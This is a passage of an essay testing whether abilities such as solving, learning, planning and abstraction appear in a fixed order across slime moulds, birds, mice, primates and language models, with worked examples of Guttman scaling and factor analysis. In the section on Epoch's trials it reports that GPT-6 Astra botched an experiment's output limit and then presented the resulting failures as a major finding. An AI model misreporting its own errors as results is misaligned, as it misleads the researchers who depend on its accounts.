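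R² ignores some differences that matter. If people rate the blame in three cases at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, and a model rates it at 60, 70 and 80, R² is 1, even though the model's ratings are high in all three cases. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers, and the models fell short of the human standard on that comparison too.

The conversion changed less than in CheeseBench, but it limited which experiments could be included. The format cannot yet handle experiments in which each step depends on the participant's last answer, and the analysis ignores how long people take to respond. Wu and colleagues suggest that the low scores for video may come from trouble seeing what happens or handling such long inputs, and either problem could hide a good understanding of the events.

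Even a perfect match would show only that a model answers as people do, not that it is more able. A model that reasoned better than people about some problem would lose points for it. Wu and colleagues doubt that this explains the low scores, because in the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 11 experiments are too few to rule it out for the other 247. Their measure of resemblance to humans is careful, but it would be a poor common scale of intelligence because it would judge other animals, such as crows, by how closely they resemble people.

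### Tests that a model may have read

A language model may already have been trained on the test it is taking, along with the correct answers and years of discussion of both. The closest equivalent for an animal is having taken part in a similar experiment before, which its keepers can usually find out.

Tests of "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe, show how hard this problem is to solve. In a typical test, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and another person moves it. A child who understands false beliefs expects the first person to look in the original place. GPT-4 matched people on published tests, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) notes that those tests were probably in its training data. When other researchers wrote new tests, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on one set and did about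 as well as six-year-old children on another. Memory of the published tests may therefore have raised its scores, but cannot explain all of its success.

Changing a familiar test is another way to detect memorisation. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that this changed what the person believed, which looks like reciting a memorised answer. But when other researchers spelled out what a transparent bag implies, many of the errors disappeared. This suggests that the models had more trouble understanding transparent bags than reasoning about beliefs. Altering a test can therefore introduce a new difficulty, just as new apparatus can for an animal. These models are several generations old, so the results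 are more useful as a lesson in method than as a guide to current AI.

Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by showing models the materials of published experiments and asking for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments (about 17%), more than any other model. Its answers were not significantly closer to human answers on experiments whose titles it guessed more accurately. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could have learned an experiment's results from a textbook without learning the paper's title. Bugaud reports no comparable check for the rodent tasks, although scientists have published descriptions of these mazes for decades, and a model that recognised a maze from its map could choose the right actions before earning any reward.

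## Do abilities appear in a fixed order?

A scale of ability levels works only if every system with a later ability also has the earlier ones. The sociologist Louis Guttman devised a test for this kind of nesting in the 1940s, while studying the attitudes of American soldiers. If abilities nest perfectly, we can tell which ones a system has from how many it has.

Four abilities that are each either present or absent can combine in 16 ways. Suppose the abilities are ordered A, B, C, D, and any organism or AI system that has one of them also has all the earlier ones. Then only five combinations can occur: none, A alone, A and B, A to C, or all four. The claim becomes stronger with each ability added, since ten abilities ordered this way allow only 11 of 1,024 combinations.

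Real data rarely fit perfectly, so Guttman counted errors. An error is an entry that one would have to change to turn a system's pattern into a permitted one. The measure of fit is

reproducibility = 1 − errors / entries

Here is an example with invented results for six systems:

| System | A | B | C | D | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no | 0 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |
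| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

Three errors in 24 entries give a reproducibility of 0.875, just below the customary minimum of 0.90. Deciding each entry by coin toss would still give about 0.80 on average, because five of the 16 possible patterns contain no errors, nine contain one and two contain two.

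Later researchers therefore added a second measure, the share of errors that the order removes compared with guessing the more common answer for each ability. In the table, guessing produces eight errors and the order produces three, so the order removes five of the eight, or 0.625. The customary minimum is 0.60, so the data pass this test although they fail the first.

Even a perfect score would not prove that one ability depends on another, because the order may only reflect how hard the tests are. A tester who pairs an easy memory task with a hard planning task will find that planning comes later, but might find the reverse with a hard memory task and an easy planning task. The best evidence against an order is therefore a system that does well on hard tests of the supposedly later ability but fails easy tests of the earlier one.

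Hochberg's grid of abilities nests perfectly, whether one counts its bracketed entries as "yes" or "no". But he filled it in by judgement and for broad classes, so it is a hypothesis to test, not a result.

### Decisions in a slime mould

In *Decision-making without a brain* (2016), Chris Reid and colleagues gave the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of two slot machines pays better without wasting too many coins on the worse one. The slime mould could spread in two directions, with different amounts of food in each. It sampled both and usually came to favour the richer side, even when the food was scattered at random.

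The slime mould's choices depended on both how often it found food and how much it found each time. Reid and colleagues compared several rules that could have produced these choices. In the rule that fit best, the slime mould exploits each side in proportion to the reward it has found there so far. This is more complex than a simple reflex but much simpler than calculating the ideal choice.

This seems to conflict with Hochberg's four steps. He reserves the third, integrating two or more uncertainties, for cognitively complex animals and humans, yet the slime mould, a single cell, seems to combine the frequency and size of its rewards. A defender could reply that the cell may need to track only the total food absorbed on each side, which already reflects both. But the same reply would apply to many animals, and it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system combines two pieces of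 information or responds to a single quantity that reflects both.

Slime moulds may also learn. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, made slime moulds cross a bridge containing bitter but harmless quinine or caffeine to reach food. The moulds hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed as readily as those on a plain bridge. Their aversion returned after a two-day break, so they had not simply become unable to detect the substance.

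Neither experiment requires a slime mould to look ahead. A system that solves problems and learns but does not plan fits the proposed order, but it also fits many other orders.

### Planning in birds

Planning is harder to observe than a choice between two food sources. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and choosing the one with the highest expected value. An animal can prepare for the future without simulating anything, because evolution or past rewards have shaped its behavior.

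Researchers use a two-step task to try to tell whether people are planning or just repeating rewarded choices. A player makes a first choice, which usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another, and then picks an option that may pay money. Suppose the first choice leads to the less usual pair, and the player wins. A player who just repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again, while a player who plans will switch, because the other first choice leads to the winning pair more reliably. People do a mixture of both. But Kuperwajs and colleagues note that more sophisticated learning without planning might produce the same choices as planning, and that planning from mistaken assumptions can look like simple learning.

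Tests on birds have the same problem. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Raby and colleagues taught jays that one room had breakfast in the morning and another did not. When the birds unexpectedly received storable food in the evening, they stored more of it in the room without breakfast. They might have been providing for the next morning, or just have learned to store food wherever it had been scarce.

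*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment for which these two explanations predicted different results. The jays matched neither prediction and spread their food about evenly over the available places. Because they were a different species from the scrub jays, this finding does not refute the earlier result, but it makes that result harder to rely on.

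In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to open a box with a stone tool. They then took the box away and offered the birds a tray with the tool and several useless objects. The ravens chose the tool about four times in five, and usually used it correctly when the box came back 15 minutes later. The ravens did at least as well with a 17-hour wait, and they also saved tokens they could later exchange for food.

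Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf objected that the tool had repeatedly led to food during training, so the ravens might have picked it because they had come to value it, not because they expected the box. Johan Lind's *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) supported this objection with a computer simulation. The simulated learners had no model of the future, but they could learn to value an object that had led to reward, and they chose much as the ravens did.

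Taylor and Suddendorf helped run a later experiment on New Caledonian crows that addresses the objection more directly. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle and colleagues showed the crows one of several devices with food inside. Five minutes later the crows chose among five objects, and ten minutes after that they could use the device. They picked the tool that suited the device they had seen and passed over tools that had been useful on other occasions. A general liking for rewarded tools can't explain this choice. A learned link between each device and its tool might explain it, but the crows would still have to act on that link before the device was available.

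Brain recordings from rats provide independent evidence. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells that normally respond to particular places fire in sequence for places along the paths ahead, and Kuperwajs and colleagues report that these sequences closely match where the rat then goes. At least some birds and mammals therefore probably consider future steps. It is less certain whether they divide a goal into subgoals, as Hochberg's definition of planning requires.

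In these experiments, a raven has to learn to open the box with the tool before anyone can test whether it saves the tool for later. The experiments therefore could not have found a bird that can plan but cannot solve problems, which would contradict the order. Most planning tests that involve tools have the same limitation, so they can only show which problem solvers can also plan.

### Dividing a problem for someone else

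Experiments on people can separate solving from planning more clearly, because an experimenter can do one of them for the participant. In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (2017), John Duncan and colleagues used puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the participant works out the missing item in a pattern. Each item combined several features that followed separate rules. Participants drew their answers and could work on one feature at a time, so the puzzles required little speed or memory, and each part was trivial on its own.

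People who scored low on standard reasoning tests still did badly when the features appeared together, but they did nearly as well as the high scorers when the layout separated the features. They had been able to solve every part, so their difficulty was in dividing the problem up.

The result is less clear in children. In the experiment with 115 children described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues found that separating the parts of a problem helped a great deal, but it didn't help children with lower reasoning scores more than the others. In Duncan's experiment with adults, the high scorers may have had little room to improve, which would have narrowed the gap by itself. Both studies support the claim that dividing a problem is a separate difficulty from solving its parts. The adult study better supports the further claim that people differ mainly in how well they divide problems.

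The puzzles don't show whether anyone can divide a problem correctly but fail to solve its parts. An experimenter could test this by asking participants only to mark out the parts of a puzzle, and separately giving them each part to solve. Even then, seeing that a figure has three features is only some of what Hochberg means by planning.

### Planning and abstraction in current AI

In Hochberg's grid, AI has neither planning nor abstraction. The planning entry was already debatable when he drew up the grid. Looking six steps ahead with 30 options at each step means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, possible sequences. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe how people cope by dropping unpromising branches and dividing the task into subtasks. Programs that search selectively have reached superhuman performance in complex games. But Hochberg's definition of planning requires dividing a goal into subgoals,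 and a program can search through moves without doing that, so it need not be planning in his sense.

AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps, provide a better test. The evaluation organisation METR measures them by their time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that by September OpenAI had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would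 take a skilled researcher several days.

A long task doesn't necessarily require planning. A programmer can spend a whole day fixing one error message after another, with each fix revealing the next problem. This is a long series of solving steps. An agent plans when it decides in advance how to divide the work and in what order to do the parts.

One experiment at Anthropic clearly meets that condition. An engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from scratch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and installer. Delegating work to a thousand agents requires dividing it into parts, and many of those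 parts, such as a disk driver, are goals that need plans of their own. This is hierarchical planning in Hochberg's sense, and it is easier to recognise than planning in a raven because the model has to put its subgoals into words to assign them.

Smaller trials support the same conclusion. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, describes asking the same model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, without specifying the steps. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming public building projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

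Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for abstraction. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof's version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Such a proof needs general concepts that cover infinitely many cases, and mathematicians usually build it from intermediate results that serve as subgoals.

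In 2024 Hochberg remarked that a computer with stored solutions to every possible goal would not need creativity or reasoning. This suggests an objection, that AI systems may succeed by retrieving stored solutions rather than by reasoning. Stored solutions could explain some successes on familiar tasks, but not the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had proved it before. Since a person took part in the work, the proof is better evidence of what Claude can contribute to abstract work than of what it can do alone.

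### Uneven results

Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but this ordering is only rough. If long tasks always required the abilities needed for shorter ones, an agent would succeed at everything below a certain length and fail at everything above it, as on a perfect Guttman scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but climbs steadily beyond that. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

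The kind of task matters as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

| Research tasks at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Work that takes people 2 to 4 hours, March | 23% |
| Work that takes people 2 to 4 hours, October | 46% |
| Work that takes people 4 to 8 hours, March | 13% |
| Work that takes people 4 to 8 hours, October | 35% |
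| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

In October, success was 11 points lower in the longer band than in the shorter one, while the best and worst kinds of task differed by 54 points. Length may also explain some of that 54-point gap, since monitoring could involve shorter assignments. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the improvement since March is also hard to interpret exactly.

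Agents seem weaker at deciding what to do than at doing it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and planning experiments among their remaining problems. When OpenAI's researchers named central ideas behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited all of them to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights (Infobae reports both). So the division between human ideas and machine execution may already be weakening.

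METR found a similar gap when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. The general trend is rapid improvement, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

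The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own everyday work and graded them as it would grade employees. In October the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models.

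In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The standard is demanding, and a model that falls short of it may still plan well. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

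The model's mistake with the pilot experiment seems to be the opposite of what Duncan saw in his participants, who could solve the parts of a problem but could not divide it into those parts. The model had a sensible overall aim but got one step wrong. This one failure does not show that the model is unable to solve problems or correct errors, because it needs both abilities to write long programs. But it shows how much a plan depends on reliable steps. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and any failure ruins the plan, it succeeds about 54% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds only 36% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its errors can do much better, which is why mistaking a failure for a discovery is so harmful.

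Whether an agent counts as having an ability also depends on how reliably it must succeed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents doing real work inside the companies can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear assignments and faulty tools. On METR's tests, the equivalent figure was already 4 hours for a leading model in early 2026. A tester who requires 80% success on messy work could therefore conclude that an agent lacks an ability, while another who requires 50% success on tidier tasks concludes that the agent has it. Guttman's method requires a "yes" or "no" in every cell but doesn't specify how to choose between these standards.

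### Learning from experience

Learning is the best candidate for an early ability that AI lacks. In a language model, "learning" can refer to three processes. Training changes the model itself and takes enormous amounts of text and practice. During a task, the model can pick up rules from examples, instructions and the results of its actions, but this doesn't change it permanently. Between tasks, it normally keeps only what it or its operators have saved, for example as notes. By contrast, a crow's brain changes as the crow acts, and it retains what the crow learned the next day.

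Current models can learn within a task. In Bugaud's text versions of animal experiments, the best ones did about as well as rodents are estimated to do. They are less reliable when the lesson is implicit. Hong and colleagues found them weaker at picking up patterns from examples than at well-defined work such as coding. Even with many samples of Epoch's graphic style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one.

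AI systems' capacity for lasting learning is more doubtful. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 assessment. That model is no longer current, and agents can now keep extensive files about past work. An agent can read its notes instead of remembering for many purposes, as a person with amnesia might use a diary, but notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

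Whether AI contradicts the order therefore depends partly on what "learning" means. If training counts, language models learned before they could plan, as Hochberg would expect. If only lasting change from a system's own experience counts, a model without saved notes can plan an operating system but can't learn in the way a slime mould does when it gets used to quinine. Under Guttman's method, having the later ability without the earlier one would count as an error.

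### Machines and the evolutionary order

A system breaks the order only if it has a later ability without an earlier one. An AI system that solves, learns, plans and abstracts fits the order, even though Hochberg's grid marks it as unable to plan. The simplest response is to correct the grid.

Uneven performance is not enough to disprove a fixed order either. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. However, a task that people find simple need not involve an ability that the harder task requires. Most adults handle objects easily, for instance, while AI systems are still learning to do it. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times. Humans evolved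 such skills before mathematics, but no mathematical proof requires them.

Alternatively, the order can be read as a claim about evolution that was not meant to cover machines. The theory's wording partly supports this reading. Hochberg bases the levels on the "hypothetical order in evolutionary appearance" of the abilities, and expects improvements in planning to lag behind solving because they require a lot of resources. In 2024 he wrote that the "emergence and evolution" of intelligence must begin with solving, and in 2025 he narrowed this to its "evolutionary emergence". But both versions present the theory as applying to all systems and place AI in the same grid as organisms.

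There are good reasons to expect machines to acquire abilities in a different order from the one in which they evolved. Unlike natural selection, developers can work on an ability for years before it is useful, and they can connect separate programs with complementary abilities. They also train language models on human writing, which includes plans, proofs and explanations by people who already had all the abilities in the grid. A model can acquire these abilities without going through the stages that produced them in humans.

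The evolutionary reading is therefore more convincing. The evidence from slime moulds, birds and people is compatible with it, though none of those experiments could test it fully. Only the practical dependence of planning on solving carries over to machines. This dependence doesn't determine which abilities any single machine must have, because another program or a person can do the solving.

Accepting this reading weakens the grid as a common scale. With the original entries, AI ranked below the class that contains vertebrates and cephalopods. A firm "yes" for planning would put AI ahead of that class on planning, where the animals' entry is in brackets. But the animals would still be ahead on accuracy, where they have a firm "yes" and AI's entry is in brackets. Because each would be ahead on a different entry, the cautious rule could no longer rank a language model above or below a crow.

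## Is there one general ability behind the scores?

The cautious rule can't rank a crow against a language model because each is ahead on something. That would matter less if scores on most tests mainly reflected one general ability. A single number would then lose little, because every score in a profile would give nearly the same information. But if the abilities are largely independent, combining the scores into one number loses most of the information in them.

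In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general intelligence, or *g*. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) calls the pattern one of the most replicated findings about differences between people, and cites a survey of more than 460 human data sets. Researchers still disagree about what causes the pattern.

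### How factor analysis works

Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and their scores have these invented correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

In factor analysis, a researcher assumes that every test partly reflects a hidden variable, the factor. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 fit this table exactly. Vocabulary and arithmetic, for example, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

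A test's squared loading is the share of its variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor accounts for. The four squared loadings average 0.44, so this factor accounts for 44% of the variance across the four tests. The usual figure for human tests is about 40%.

Many researchers use principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted total that captures as much of the spread as possible, including what is peculiar to each test. For the same table it gives 57%. If k tests all correlate at r, the first component's share is

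share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Even four unrelated tests would give 25%, so percentages from studies with different methods and numbers of tests are only roughly comparable.

Both methods take the weights for a total score from the data, but those weights still depend on which tests the researcher chooses. If three of the four tests had been about vocabulary, the factor would mostly have reflected vocabulary.

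Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a factor can also appear when no single ability affects every test. Suppose attention, memory and speed are unrelated in some population. One test depends equally on attention and memory, another on memory and speed, and a third on speed and attention. Any two tests then share one skill and correlate at 0.5. A single factor fits these correlations perfectly and accounts for half the variance, even though no skill affects all three tests.

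Another possibility is that abilities start out independent and then help one another grow. A large vocabulary makes reading easier, for instance, and reading enlarges vocabulary. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that this process can produce the same pattern of correlations.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the general factor is also a feature of a population, not of any individual in it. If all the mice in a colony had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no factor, even if every mouse were highly intelligent. A strong factor therefore doesn't mean that a population is intelligent, or that its members are good at a wide range of things.

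### Differences within a species

Some of the best animal evidence comes from mice. In a 2008 experiment included in Burkart and colleagues' review, Kolata and colleagues gave 241 mice a standard set of five tasks, such as finding the way through a maze and telling smells apart. One factor accounted for 38% of the variance in the scores. If the scores were unrelated, a factor would account for only about 24% in a sample of that size, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

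It is still a weak guide to individual mice. If the 38% comes from a principal component analysis, as is common in this research, two tasks typically correlated at about 0.22. If scores follow a bell curve, a mouse that beats another on one task would beat it on a second task about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the tasks were unrelated.

Later work makes it less likely that the factor merely reflects physical fitness or anxiety. Matzel and colleagues found that running speed, balance and fear did not explain it in 43 mice. Mice with higher scores explored more, but anti-anxiety drugs increased exploration without improving learning. Training the mice's working memory raised their scores on the factor.

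The results for chimpanzees depend on the analysis. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks and found a general factor. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) used 15 tasks from the same set and found two factors in 106 chimpanzees and three in 105 two-year-old children, but no clear general factor in either species. Psychologists first found a general factor in humans, so the lack of a clear one in the children suggests that the choice of tasks or the method partly explains the result.

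One such choice is whether to "rotate" the factors, redefining them so that each test correlates mainly with one. This can hide a general factor by spreading it over several narrower ones. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, identify this problem in earlier research on dogs. They gave 129 dogs seven cognitive tasks and found a common factor above the narrower ones.

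Small samples create the opposite risk of finding a factor that doesn't exist. In 2013 Isden and colleagues reported a factor that accounted for 44% of the variance among 11 bowerbirds on six tasks. With so few birds, a factor would account for roughly 35 to 40% on average even if the scores were unrelated, because chance correlations are large in small samples. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* notes that in three studies of this kind, 6 to 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) also warns that researchers who misapply these methods can get spurious results.

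A genuine factor may reflect something narrower than general intelligence. In a commentary on the review, Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea point out that many animal tests require trial-and-error learning. A bird that quickly links a colour with food may also quickly link a place with food, and so do well on tests of both colour and spatial learning. They suggest adding tests in which an animal learns a rule and then has to apply it to something new. If the factor also predicted success on those tests, it would be harder to explain as learning speed alone.

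### Differences between species

Researchers can also treat each species as a single test-taker and compare average scores. Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined published results for 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of task, including tool use, detours and reversal learning. One factor fitted the results well, and the great apes ranked above all the other groups. The review gives the factor's strength as 85%, but describes this figure in one place as the share of species rankings the factor predicted correctly and in another as the share of variance it explained.

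The pattern is strong under either description, and it extends to new data. Burkart and colleagues calculate that the factor accounts for about two thirds of the variation in species' scores on MacLean and colleagues' self-control tasks. They acknowledge that the factor will be stronger in a sample running from lemurs to apes than in a sample of close relatives, because the species in the wider sample differ more in overall performance.

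A factor across species does not imply one within each species. Here are invented scores for two animals from each of three groups:

| Group | First animal: memory, reasoning | Second animal: memory, reasoning | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemurs | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Monkeys | 5, 7 | 7, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Apes | 8, 10 | 10, 8 | 9, 9 |

The group averages for memory and reasoning rise together perfectly, but within each group the animal with the better memory is worse at reasoning. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

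Even if a general factor exists both within and between species, the two factors may have different causes. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argue in their commentary that harmful mutations could produce the factor within a species by lowering several abilities at once, while differences in brain size could produce the factor between species. Neither explanation requires a general-purpose ability. Franck Ramus adds that even a mind made entirely of specialised parts would show a general factor, because the parts share genes, nerve cells and nutrition.

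Burkart and colleagues accept that a common factor alone is not enough to establish general intelligence, and they propose a test. Specialised instincts should correlate with other abilities less strongly than learned skills do if the factor reflects general intelligence, but just as strongly if it reflects only general health or sound brain tissue. Until someone runs such tests on more species, the primate results are good evidence that some species do better on a wide range of tasks, but not good evidence of why they do.

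The evidence from natural behaviour is less secure. In a study of 62 primate species, Reader and colleagues (2011) found that one factor accounted for 65% of the variance in reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and similar behaviour. David Shuker and colleagues object that observers see more of every behaviour in species that live in large groups because they are watching more animals. Reader and colleagues tried to correct for the number of studies, but that doesn't remove this bias.

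Analyses that combine individuals from several species have had less success finding a general factor. Amici and colleagues (2012) found none among 99 primates of seven species on 17 tasks. Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues blame tasks that are too easy or too hard for one of the species, since such tasks can't reveal differences within it. As the researchers dropped the tasks on which human children varied least, the children's lead over chimpanzees matched the tasks' loadings on the general factor more closely. But the match became almost perfect only when three tasks were left, and three points can easily fall close to a line by chance.

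Robert Sternberg doubts that researchers have chosen the right tasks. Rural Kenyan children he studied could treat malaria with herbal medicines but did poorly on school-style tests, and he thinks animal tests likewise reflect human ideas of cleverness. He would judge each species by how well it copes with its own surroundings. Burkart and colleagues reply that growing a thicker coat for winter is also a way of coping, but not an intelligent one. Their reply is fair, but a different selection of tasks might still produce a different factor.

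### Language models

The same methods work on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Early studies found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three factors, one each for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single general factor.

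Two analyses from 2026 support the same conclusion. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examines many models at once, while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracks the general factor over time.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
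| Krakauer, original scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between tests in a larger set of eight. With that correlation, a model that beats another on one test would also beat it on a second about 81% of the time, so a single number is far more useful for comparing these models than for comparing mice.

A general factor is compatible with the uneven performance described earlier, because it describes how models differ from each other, not how one model's performance varies across tasks. For example, every model may be better at monitoring a training run than at writing code, while the models that are best at one are also best at the other.

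Progress over time explains some of the factor. Newer laptops have more storage and sharper screens than older ones, even though storage and sharpness are separate properties. Krakauer therefore compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so models that scored higher than expected on one test still tended to do so on the others.

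This adjustment does not remove the effect of size, because companies release large and small models at the same time. In the 2023 analysis, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Size could be a common cause of the scores without being an ability, as brain size might be for primates.

Differences in training data could also explain why scores on different tests rise together. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but a model that learned from more or better text than the others would probably improve on many tests at once. Ilić and Gignac therefore think the scores are better described as achievement than as intelligence.

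Some of the correlation comes from the tests themselves. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contains science and mathematics questions, so it overlaps with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* reports that scores on the two tests correlate more strongly than the general factor can explain. Developers also prepare their models for well-known tests, which may raise several scores together.

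Krakauer found narrower groups of tests beneath the general factor. One pairs competition mathematics with advanced science questions, and another pairs school arithmetic with writing code. After he removed the factor, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. The method alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because removing the first component from five tests with nearly equal loadings forces each model's remainders to add up to almost zero. The negative average therefore doesn't show that models trade one skill for another. The adjusted scores are better evidence for the groups. Correlations within the groups were 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.47 between school arithmetic and advanced science.

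He also suggests that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, its share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from only four models, and with so few, even random scores would put well over half the variance on one component. The trend is plausible, but these data can't establish it.

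### When two sets of scores are not comparable

A general factor among mice and another among language models do not add up to one factor for both. Joining the two scales requires measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. A simple model of a test score is

score = starting level + loading × ability + chance

Under invariance, each test has the same starting level and loading in both groups, so equally able members of the two groups can expect equal scores. *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives an example where invariance would probably fail. Researchers could partly predict people's intelligence from their "likes" on a social network, with a correlation of 0.39. Liking science, thunderstorms and curly fries went with higher scores, but a simple program could click "like" on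 all three without being intelligent.

Failures of invariance can be invisible in the correlations. Suppose rats take two tasks and language models take text versions of them. In these invented formulas, ability is 0 for the average member of each group:

| Group | Maze score | Lever-pressing score |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 50 + 10 × ability | 70 + 5 × ability |
| Language models | 20 + 10 × ability | 90 + 5 × ability |

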